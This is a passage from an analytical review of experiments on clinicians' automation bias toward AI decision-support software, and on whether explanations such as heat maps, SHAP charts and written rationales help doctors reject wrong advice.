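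Colleagues can also influence a doctor's decision. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about whether to stop the software's recommendation. Only two of the 38 doctors changed their minds. Both were junior, and both accepted a dangerous recommendation they had intended to stop. Two people are too few to estimate how often this would happen on a real ward. If it did, a record containing only the patient's data, the software's output and the final dose would make it look as though the software alone had persuaded the doctor.

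The experiment's design probably made the doctors look more careful than they would be at work. The dangerous doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, which would keep doctors alert, and there was no time pressure. The doctors also knew that nobody had yet tested the program on new patients. However, their mistakes could not hurt anyone, so some may have taken less care.

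### The same advice under two names

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether doctors' opinions of software indicate how much they rely on it. Each of the 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine received eight chest X-rays with suggested diagnoses, six of them right and two wrong. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions, but half of the participants believed they came from an AI system and the other half believed they came from an experienced radiologist.

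After each case, the doctors rated the quality of the advice, including how useful it was and how much they trusted its source. The radiologists rated it about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as coming from AI, while the other doctors showed no significant difference. But the label had no significant effect on the accuracy of either group's diagnoses, whereas wrong advice made both groups much less accurate. Among the radiologists, 28% accepted both wrong diagnoses, as did 42% of the other doctors. So the radiologists followed AI advice as much as other advice, even though they rated it lower.

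Their ratings were somewhat informative. Radiologists rated wrong advice a point lower than correct advice, and both groups felt less confident when their diagnosis was wrong. "Accuracy" also has a narrow meaning here, since a doctor scored a correct diagnosis simply by agreeing with correct advice. Because every doctor received advice on every case, the experiment can't show how many of the errors they would have made on their own.

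In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with 223 doctors and the same X-rays, but with only correct advice. The radiologists in this study did not rate AI advice lower than human advice. According to the abstract, the doctors rated AI advice higher, but the results show no significant difference. Gaube and colleagues suggest that people forgive a mistake by a human adviser more easily than one by software. If so, a doctor's rating of a program depends partly on whether she has recently noticed it make a mistake. The radiologists were also more confident in their diagnoses when they thought the advice came from AI, but they were not significantly more accurate.

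### Asking about influence directly

Researchers have continued to collect both kinds of evidence since 2025. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten radiologists staged lung cancers with a simulated AI system and consistently rated its explanations as useful for confirming or challenging its advice. Given the experiments on sepsis, these ratings are not enough to conclude that the explanations changed what the radiologists did.

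*Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* instead compares cancer specialists' decisions before and after they saw a recommendation. Specialists tended to change their decisions more when the recommendation differed more from their first decision, with correlations of 0.53 for lung cancer and 0.60 for liver cancer. These figures probably overstate the influence a little. A specialist whose first answer was unusually high by chance would tend to give a lower one the second time even without a recommendation, and this would look like a move towards the recommendation.

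Clinicians can also correctly recognize that software affected them but misjudge the value of that effect. In the trial *From Tool to Teammate*, nearly all the clinicians agreed that the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their list of possible diagnoses. Some had given the AI their own list first. In 48% of a small sample of these cases, all three of the clinician's diagnoses reappeared in the AI's answer, compared with 3% when the AI answered without being given them. Some of the clinicians' added confidence may therefore have come from the AI repeating their own diagnoses.

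None of these comparisons tests whether people can accurately report how much the advice influenced them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment in which people ranked options with help from a conversational AI, comes closer. It records whether they recognised the AI's influence and, separately, how much their decisions changed. Researchers could run a similar test in the mock ward at Imperial. After the second prescription, they would ask the doctor how much of the change was due to the advice on the screen. A second group of doctors would prescribe twice without seeing any advice, to show how much doses change without it.

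## How does automation bias arise, and why does agreement conceal it?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to take the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, instead of checking other evidence. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among users of clinical decision support. A doctor who accepts a wrong output may have done so without checking it, or she may have checked it against the patient and found it convincing.

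*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice. For example, a program labels a harmless shadow on a scan as a tumour, and she orders a biopsy. In an error of omission, she misses something because the software did not flag it. For example, the program marks nothing, and she overlooks a small tumour near the edge of the image.

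Errors of omission are harder to study than errors of commission. When the program flags nothing, the clinician has nothing to accept or reject, and the patient's record may not show that the program was running. To detect the effect, researchers have to compare how often radiologists find the tumours it fails to mark, with and without the program. The experiments with the clearest figures measure errors of commission.

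### Why clinicians stop checking

The simplest cause of automation bias is that accepting the software's answer saves effort. Suppose software is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a thorough check takes five minutes and catches 7 of the 10 errors. Checking every case takes 500 minutes, or more than an hour for each error caught. A clinician with a full waiting room could reasonably decide that other patients need that hour more. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify, which fits this account.

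Clinicians may also believe that the software is better than they are. Rosbach and colleagues cite 1992 work by John Lee and Neville Moray, who found that people weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in themselves. A novice makes a sensible choice when she follows a program that is more accurate than she is. Her belief in the program becomes a problem when she applies it to a patient unlike those the developers had in mind.

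The evidence on time pressure is less clear. In theory, people in a hurry have less attention to spare for checking. But outside medicine, some experiments have found that people rely on automation more when time is short, and others that they rely on it less. Part of the reason may be that reading advice also takes time.

Diffused responsibility means each party assumes another is checking the software. The doctor trusts that the hospital tested it, and the hospital trusts that the doctor will catch the software's mistakes. A trial registration reproduced by MedPath lists this among the possible causes of automation bias, along with fatigue and financial incentives that favour speed. The trial varied only the quality of the advice, so it can't distinguish between these hypotheses.

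A clinician can also check carefully and still end up too close to the software's answer. Psychologists call this anchoring. A number people have already seen pulls their own estimate towards it, even if they know it is irrelevant. Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring as a facet of automation bias, but the difference between anchoring and failing to check carefully matters in practice, because telling a pathologist to count more cells may not help if the "40%" on the screen affects how she counts them.

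### What to divide by

Researchers need a clinician's first judgement to find out whether wrong advice changed her mind. Suppose a doctor decides whether each of 100 X-rays shows pneumonia, and then sees the software's answer. She is right 80 times on her own and the software is right 90 times, and their errors are independent.

| Her first judgement | Software | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72 |
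| Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | 18 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 |

Wrong advice can only do damage in the 8 cases where she was right and the software was wrong. The rate at which she abandons correct judgements is therefore

abandonment rate = correct first judgements changed to wrong after wrong advice / all cases with a correct first judgement and wrong advice.

The matching measure for good advice is

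refusal rate = wrong first judgements kept despite correct advice / all cases with a wrong first judgement and correct advice.

If she switches to the software's answer in 2 of the 8 cases, her abandonment rate is 25%. If she keeps her own answer in 9 of the 18, her refusal rate is 50%. Her accuracy then rises from 80% to 87%, because she gains nine correct answers and loses two, but the accuracy figure alone would not show that she had lost any.

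Published rates often use a different denominator. Rosbach and colleagues report that Goddard and colleagues, in a 2012 systematic review, proposed counting the correct judgements that people overturn after wrong advice, and that earlier medical studies put the figure at between 6% and 11%. Rosbach and colleagues' own figure is 7%, or 38 cases out of 560. But the 560 are all the assessments made with the software's help, including those in which it was right and so could not have misled anyone. If the participant had been right and the software wrong in 200 of them, the abandonment rate would be 19%, and if in only 100, it would be 38%.

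Rosbach and colleagues also cite a pooled analysis in which wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong clinical judgement by 26% in relative terms. If doctors working alone would get 20 in 100 cases wrong, doctors given wrong advice would get about 25 wrong.

### Counting tumour cells against the clock

The 38 cases come from an experiment with 28 people who work in pathology, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they repeated the task with a program's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

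Laboratories need to know the percentage of tumour in a sample because a genetic test can miss a mutation if there is too little. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it correctly placed the sample above or below 25%, the minimum for one common kind of DNA sequencing. The study used a real program, which was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on many of the others.

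In 67 cases, participants moved to the program's side of the 25% line after starting on the other side. They were wrong to move in 38 cases and right in 29. Yet participants' average error fell, from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. This is possible because the average counts every point of error equally, whereas the laboratory cares most about which side of the line an estimate falls on. If a pathologist moves from 70% to 60% when the truth is 55%, her error falls by 10 points, but the patient's treatment probably stays the same. If she moves from 24% to 27% when the truth is 23%, her error rises by only 3 points, but she has sent an unsuitable sample for testing.

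Participants overturned 19 correct judgements in both conditions, with and without the countdown. Their wrong answers were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but the evidence is weak. There were only 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

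They have better evidence that people in a hurry lean on the program more. For each case, they calculated

reliance = |aided estimate − first estimate| / (|aided estimate − program's estimate| + |aided estimate − first estimate|).

The result is 0 if the participant keeps her first estimate and 1 if she adopts the program's. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. However, the formula does not account for the direction of the change. A pathologist who first says 30%, sees the program's 40% and then says 20% has moved away from the advice, but she still scores 0.33. Ordinary inconsistency therefore counts as reliance, and people may well be less consistent when they have only ten seconds.

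A second analysis does take direction into account. It gave the participant's first estimate a weight of 0.55 and the program's estimate 0.44, which suggests that the two mattered almost equally. As in the mock intensive care ward, however, no group made both estimates unaided, so part of the 0.44 and some of the 38 overturned judgements may be due to participants changing their minds without the program's influence.

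### Wrong advice on mammograms

A well-known experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and saw a suggested grade for each. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The researchers made the first ten correct so that the product would seem reliable, and made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

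| Radiologists | Correct grades with correct suggestions | Correct grades with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the grades wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists did not grade the mammograms on their own first, so these rates do not measure how often they abandoned a correct judgment. A radiologist who would have graded 60% of mammograms correctly unaided would gain about 20 percentage points from correct suggestions and lose about 40 from wrong ones, and the difference between the rates in the table is the sum of that gain and loss.

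An experiment with an unaided comparison suggests that the loss is real. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below what they managed without any. (The review also credits correct advice with multiplying the probability of a right decision by ten. This must refer to the odds, since no probability above 10% can rise tenfold.)

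### Wrong advice from language models

Large language models give advice in fluent, confident prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that this makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested the idea directly.

Researchers have tested whether wrong advice from a language model misleads doctors who know the risks. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference works. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

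Three assessors scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them without knowing which group each doctor was in. The doctors with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% and the others 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If these averages cover all six cases and the planted errors caused the whole difference, the drop was about twice as large in the three cases that contained them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger still among the doctors who read the wrong advice.

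The doctors were not in much of a hurry, with more than 12 minutes per case, and they did not have to use the recommendations. Their training evidently did not make them immune to automation bias, but the trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. The trial also shares a limitation with the mammogram experiment, because the comparison group received good advice rather than none.

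Other doctors have resisted wrong advice. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports an experiment in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady when an AI system gave them wrong advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students deferred to the advice noticeably more than physicians did. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because a planted error misleads only people who cannot recognise it. A doctor who sees asthma every week will notice a bad recommendation about asthma, but may still accept one about a rare blood vessel disease.

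### What makes clinicians more or less likely to follow advice

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* includes ten studies that examined how expertise affects clinicians' actions. Five found that experts agreed with the software less often, and five found no clear relationship. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice in particular.

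The review suggests that experts accept less advice, whether good or bad, rather than that they are better at telling the two apart. If so, experience lowers the abandonment rate and raises the refusal rate, and whether an expert benefits from the software depends on how good she is without it. This may explain why nine studies in the review found that software improved the performance of experts and non-experts by similar amounts, while six found that non-experts gained more and two found that experts gained more.

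The pathology experiment also found that reliance fell with experience. It fell by 0.06 for each step up a four-step scale of years in practice, or 0.18 from bottom to top, but only two of the 28 participants were on the bottom step.

In the studies the review covers, clinicians who were less sure of their first decision were more likely to switch to the software's answer. In one study, clinicians agreed more often with advice worded as instructions than with the same kind of information in neutral terms. In another, they performed worse when the software indicated high certainty.

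Clinicians agreed with wrong advice less often than with correct advice, so they could to some extent tell the two apart. But these findings may not apply to hospitals. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical practice, and 12 used simulated software whose advice the researchers had written. Only two of the 45 measured how often clinicians agreed with wrong advice.

### Refusing good advice

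A doctor who dismisses a correct warning leaves the patient no better off than one who follows a wrong warning. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports that doctors with access to a language model did hardly better than those without it. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median diagnostic reasoning score among the 50 doctors was 76% for those with the model and 74% for those with conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources.

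Some of the doctors probably saw good advice and ignored it. Others may never have received any, because doctors have to ask the chatbot a question before it can advise them. They may have asked a poor question or none at all. The scores don't show which happened.

The scoping review of 45 studies mentions two hospital trials, one on preventing blood clots in children and the other on deciding how urgently emergency patients need care. Clinicians rejected the software's recommendation when it conflicted with their first judgement, and patients' outcomes did not change. Rejecting the advice is not always a mistake, because a clinician may know something about the patient that the software does not.

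Pathologists also seem cautious in the first report on their experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024). It describes participants as largely unwilling to adopt recommendations that contradicted their own judgement, on the grounds that they switched sides in only 67 of 560 cases. The denominator is again a problem, because participants could switch only when they and the program were on different sides of the 25% line. If that happened in 500 cases, they switched about 13% of the time, but if it happened in 100, they switched 67% of the time.

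In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*, Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 27 studies and found that opaque algorithms, insufficient training and ethical worries all reduced trust. Sixteen of the studies were purely qualitative, so they show what clinicians say about trust, which may differ from what clinicians do when they see the software's output.

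Warning clinicians about automation bias could easily make under-reliance worse. In the example of the 100 X-rays, a doctor who becomes so suspicious that she always keeps her first answer avoids 8 errors that the software would have caused but keeps 18 that it would have corrected. The scoping review therefore recommends aiming for "appropriate trust", which means accepting advice only when it deserves acceptance. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 doctors trained in AI, similarly aims to get doctors to scrutinise a recommendation more closely when it is less likely to be accurate. This aim is sound but hard to achieve, because the doctors who need such guidance cannot already tell which recommendations are wrong.

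### Why agreement reveals so little

Hospitals usually have no record of what the clinician thought before seeing the software's recommendation. They see only that the software recommended something and that the clinician did it. A manager may therefore be unable to tell who is checking the outputs and who is merely accepting them.

Take the software that is right in 90 of 100 cases. A clinician who always checks accepts the 90 correct outputs and catches 7 of the 10 errors, so she agrees with the software 93 times. A clinician who never checks agrees 100 times. Suppose the manager thinks it equally likely that a particular clinician is of either type, and then sees her agree with one output. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she checks is now

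(0.5 × 0.93) / (0.5 × 0.93 + 0.5 × 1.00) ≈ 0.48.

After one agreement, the manager's estimate of the probability that the clinician always checks the software's output falls only from 50% to 48%. After 20 agreements in a row it falls to 19%, so a long series is informative. A single rejection is much stronger evidence, because a clinician who never checks never rejects anything. But a clinician who always checks rejects only 7 outputs in 100, so the manager may have to wait a while to see a rejection.

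More accurate software makes it harder to tell from agreement whether a clinician is checking its output. If the software is right in 99 of 100 cases and a careful clinician catches 70% of its errors, she agrees with it 99.3% of the time. After 20 agreements in a row, the manager still has to put the chance that she checks at about 46%.

Most real clinicians fall between these two types, checking some outputs and not others. This makes a run of agreements even less useful, because the manager wants to know whether the clinician checked the output for the patient who came to harm, and her habits on other days can't show that.

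Agreement can also make a decision look better supported than it is. In the X-ray example, if the doctor and the software reach their answers independently, they agree in 74 of 100 cases and are right in 72 of those, or 97%. If the doctor copies the software, they agree in all 100 cases and are right in 90. A colleague who reads "AI: pneumonia" followed by the doctor's "pneumonia" may assume that the doctor assessed the X-ray independently, even if the doctor copied the software's answer.

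Overall accuracy can rise while individual errors become harder to see. Suppose a hospital first runs the software without showing the doctor its outputs. She makes errors in 20 of 100 cases, and the software disagrees with her in 18 of those 20. It also disagrees in 8 cases where she is right, so a review of the 26 disagreements would find nearly all of her errors. The hospital then shows her the outputs, and she begins to accept every one. She now makes only 10 errors, which benefits patients, but a review of disagreements would find none of them because she and the software agree on all 10. Eight of these are new errors, in patients she would have diagnosed correctly on her own.

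Automation bias is similarly hard to detect from medical notes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers tested whether a computer could tell from doctors' notes which consultations had involved a chatbot called PreA. The computer did little better than guessing, and notes from consultations with and without PreA did not differ significantly in any of five areas, including diagnosis and treatment. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors were not directly adopting the chatbot's content.

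It is good evidence that the chatbot did not change the general pattern of care. But if the chatbot were wrong about one patient in fifty and every doctor followed it, the notes as a whole would look almost the same. To find out whether doctors were checking, the researchers would have to identify the patients the chatbot was wrong about and see what the doctors did in those cases.

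## Do explanations help clinicians tell good advice from bad?

If software gives a doctor a diagnosis without reasons, she can check it only against what she knows about the patient. Developers add explanations so that she can also examine the software's reasons and reject the diagnosis if they are poor. The European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems can interpret the output correctly. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) read this requirement as assuming that explanations improve oversight.

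An explanation can also simply make advice more convincing, in which case a doctor will accept more of it whether it is right or wrong. To help her tell good advice from bad, it has to increase the difference

share of correct advice accepted − share of wrong advice accepted.

Suppose a doctor accepts 80% of correct advice and 40% of wrong advice. When the software explains its advice, she accepts 90% of the correct advice and 50% of the wrong advice. The difference is 40 points both times, so she has become no better at telling the two apart. But if most of the advice is correct, her overall accuracy will probably rise, and an experiment that reports only accuracy will make the explanations look like a success.

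### What each kind of explanation shows

Most experiments with clinicians use a list of important features, a heat map, similar cases or a written rationale.

Feature lists often come from SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features. Suppose a sepsis model uses only lactate and age, and its average prediction is 8%. For one patient, it would predict 15% given only her lactate, 11% given only her age, and 20% given both. If lactate comes first, it adds 7 points and age then adds 5. If age comes first, it adds 3 points and lactate then adds 9. SHAP averages over the two orders, so lactate receives 8 points and age 4. Ten features have more than three million possible orders, so programs usually use methods that avoid calculating every one.

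The doctor sees the result as a bar chart. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews with staff who treat heart disease, who liked these charts partly because they matched clinical experience. One clinician would have guessed that NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, mattered most, and the chart showed that it did. This is some reason to think the model is sensible in general, but the chart would look equally sensible if the laboratory had mixed up two patients' blood samples.

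*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) ranks Grad-CAM as the most common explanation method for images. A network's later layers contain a coarse grid for each visual pattern it can detect, with high numbers where the pattern occurs. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for "pneumonia" would rise if each pattern were slightly stronger. It weights each grid by that amount, adds the grids together and lays the result over the X-ray as a coloured heat map. A red patch over the lower left lung would show a radiologist where the network found its evidence, but not whether it responded to fluid, a rib or the edge of a pacemaker. Nicolson and colleagues also cite research in which the explanations from many heat map methods did not depend on the underlying model.

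A system that shows similar cases searches a collection of old images for the closest matches to the new one. In a skin disease experiment, Xu, Hu and colleagues (*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, 2025) showed only matches that had the diagnosis the software predicted. If such a system mistakes a harmless mole for melanoma, the user sees melanomas that resemble the mole but not the harmless moles that resemble it just as closely.

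A written rationale connects findings to a conclusion, for example by citing a mole's irregular border as a sign of melanoma. Xu and colleagues used one program to make the diagnosis and another, the language model GPT-4V, to write the reasons for it. Even when a single language model does both, its stated reasoning may differ from the process that led to its answer.

### Understanding, judging and justifying

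People who ask for an explanation may want to understand the model, judge a particular output or justify a decision. These aims are easy to confuse because the same heat map can be used for all three.

An engineer can study a pneumonia model by looking through thousands of its heat maps. If many of them highlight the metal marker that shows left and right on an X-ray, the model has probably learned to recognise the hospital's equipment. She can discover this without knowing whether any particular diagnosis is correct.

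A doctor on the ward has a single X-ray and wants to know whether the software's diagnosis is correct. A heat map centred on the metal marker would give her good reason to doubt it, but one centred on the lung would be much less informative, because it would probably look like that whether the diagnosis was right or wrong.

To justify prescribing antibiotics, a clinician needs facts about the patient's illness and evidence that antibiotics help people who have it. If she instead said "the software paid most attention to your left lung", the patient would be right to find that unsatisfactory.

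An explanation can help a clinician without showing how the software works, and the reverse is also possible. A rationale written by a separate language model doesn't show how the diagnostic network works, but it may draw a doctor's attention to a shadow she had overlooked. A feature list can describe the model accurately without helping her judge an output based on another patient's blood test.

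### Heat maps and biased software

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations would protect clinicians from systematically wrong software. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

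Each participant completed two cases without software and six with it, including three in which the model was deliberately biased. About half also received image-based explanations. Accuracy without the software was 73.0%, and the software changed it as follows.

| Software | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

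With explanations, clinicians recovered only about two of the eleven points they lost to the biased software, and this improvement was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a useful effect is still possible. But clinicians also did slightly better with explanations when they used the standard software, which we would not expect if explanations worked mainly as a warning.

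The heat maps in this experiment are from an earlier generation of software, but a review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reports a similar result. In the study it describes, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with a prediction, then with a prediction and a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% when the heat map was added. The increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and because the conditions came in a fixed order, practice could account for some of the overall gain.

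### Ten people who responded differently

Explanations can help some people and harm others without this showing in the average. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate fetal age by eye from ultrasound images of the head, an unfamiliar task because they normally measure the head. Each did 65 images alone, then with the software's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation showed parts of older images that looked like parts of the new one, with heat maps marking the similar areas.

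The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when participants saw the software's estimate. It fell to 14.3 days when they also saw the explanation, but this further improvement was not statistically significant. The explanations made participants slightly more confident but did not significantly change how much they trusted the software or relied on it. The software alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so participants would have done better by always accepting its estimate.

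With explanations, individual results ranged from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. One of the participants who improved most had accepted 49% of the software's estimates before seeing explanations and accepted 98% afterwards. This person wrote that the explanations had improved their "trust and understanding". Accepting more estimates made them more accurate because the software was much better than they were, but it doesn't show that they could tell its good estimates from its bad ones.

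Another participant said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at the predictions. Agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and the average error rose by 4.4 days. Relying on the model would still have been better in this case, although a confusing explanation may be a good reason to doubt a model.

Nicolson and colleagues also propose a measure of appropriate reliance. A response counts as appropriate if the participant moved towards the software's estimate when it was more accurate than her own first estimate, or did not move towards it when it was less accurate. Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2% with explanations, a change that was not significant. The measure improves on counting agreement, but someone who moved towards the software's estimate every time would still score highly if the software was usually more accurate than she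 was.

Participants who said that the explanations had helped them tended to improve more, with a correlation of 0.74. This contrasts with the sepsis prescribing experiment, in which doctors' ratings of explanations did not correlate with how closely they followed the advice. Ten people are too few to decide between the two findings. The studies also measured different things, since a doctor can follow advice more closely without becoming more accurate.

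### Explanations in clinical language

Doctors might do better with explanations that resemble their own reasoning. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested this with 63 surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products before operations. They made decisions before and after seeing a recommendation, which came alone, with a SHAP chart, or with a clinical explanation. They accepted the recommendation most when it came with the clinical explanation.

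On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete adoption), recommendations had an average influence of 0.34 on the most senior doctors when shown alone, 0.57 with a SHAP chart, and 0.73 with both the chart and a clinical interpretation. Among doctors in surgical departments, the differences were smaller and not statistically significant. Because the clinical interpretation was added to the chart, we can't tell whether doctors responded to the clinical language or just to more information.

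The study measured acceptance, trust and satisfaction, all of which can rise even when doctors follow wrong recommendations. A hospital choosing between these explanations would need to know how often doctors accepted wrong recommendations.

An explanation's format can also matter more than its content. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, which removes one feature at a time and records how the prediction changes. Members of the public and medical students found Occlusion-1 easier to understand and trusted it more. But when the researchers took format into account, the difference seemed to come mainly from a preference for text over charts.

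### Step-by-step reasoning

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short history and at least one scan. One group worked without a language model. The others received GPT-4's output as a short diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

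Radiologists who saw a model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a short diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model suggest a different explanation.

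| Output | Model's accuracy | Agreement when the model was right | Agreement when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges reflect whether the explanation itself was correct. For the ranked list, the figures concern the diagnosis at the top.)

Radiologists agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw step-by-step reasoning as when they saw a short diagnosis. The reasoning looks good at exposing errors only in comparison with a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, which did badly. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list seems complete, so doctors stop looking for other possibilities. When the model's diagnosis was right, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning agreed with it slightly more often, even if the reasoning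 contained mistakes.

Asking GPT-4 for a different format also changed its advice. One woman had tumours in her liver and a mass in an eye that had been blind for years. GPT-4 correctly diagnosed a melanoma that had spread from the eye when it was asked to reason step by step, but when asked for a list, it put "metastatic carcinoma" first and left out melanoma. Some of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may therefore have come from better diagnoses rather than from the radiologists' ability to check them.

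Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the reasoning itself from the effect of the format on the model's advice. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after they adjusted statistically for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, but it disappeared when they looked only at cases where the model was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. They rightly point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the format made most difference to the advice, but those cases can't show whether the reasoning itself helped. The radiologists also did not record a judgement before seeing the advice, so some who agreed with the model may have reached the same diagnosis independently.

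### The same rationale for experts and lay people

Xu and colleagues' experiment on skin disease shows most clearly that an explanation can persuade people without informing them. In it, 623 members of the public each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The software was right about 10 of them and wrong about 2. Its advice changed participants' accuracy by the following amounts.

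| What people saw | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With a written rationale | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Explanations that improved accuracy more when the software was right also reduced it more when the software was wrong. If these effects were the same for other software, the rationale would lead to higher average accuracy than the prediction alone whenever the software was right more than about 58% of the time. A developer who tested only for average accuracy would then choose the rationale, even though it misled people most.

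The rationales rarely described features that were not there. In one case, the software labelled a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma, and the rationale correctly described one half as not matching the other. A lay person could check this description against the photograph, find it convincing and still reach the wrong diagnosis. She would also need to know how often harmless moles are asymmetrical, which the photograph cannot show.

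Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the disease from a photograph. Without the software, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points with a bare prediction and 17.7 with a written rationale, though the difference was not statistically significant. In this experiment, as Columbia University reported, physicians' accuracy held steady despite wrong advice, and it did so with every kind of explanation. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the lead author suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the software against their training.

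This may be true, but the physicians had few correct diagnoses to lose. If they were right about 11.5% of the photographs on which the software was wrong, even complete deference would have lowered their accuracy there by only 11.5 points. The lay people started at about 70%. A physician might also have spotted the software's error but chosen another wrong diagnosis, and her accuracy would not reflect that she had spotted it.

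The comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task and deferred more often, has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were never right when the software was wrong. But the task was so difficult that someone who ignored the software could easily have met this definition by misjudging the same two or three photographs the software got wrong.

One promising effect of the written rationale was that it made physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 among physicians who saw the rationale, compared with 0.08 without the software, and the benefit persisted when the software was wrong. A physician who knows when she is likely to be mistaken can ask a dermatologist. For lay people, however, the rationale made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the software was wrong.

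### Favourable results and unread explanations

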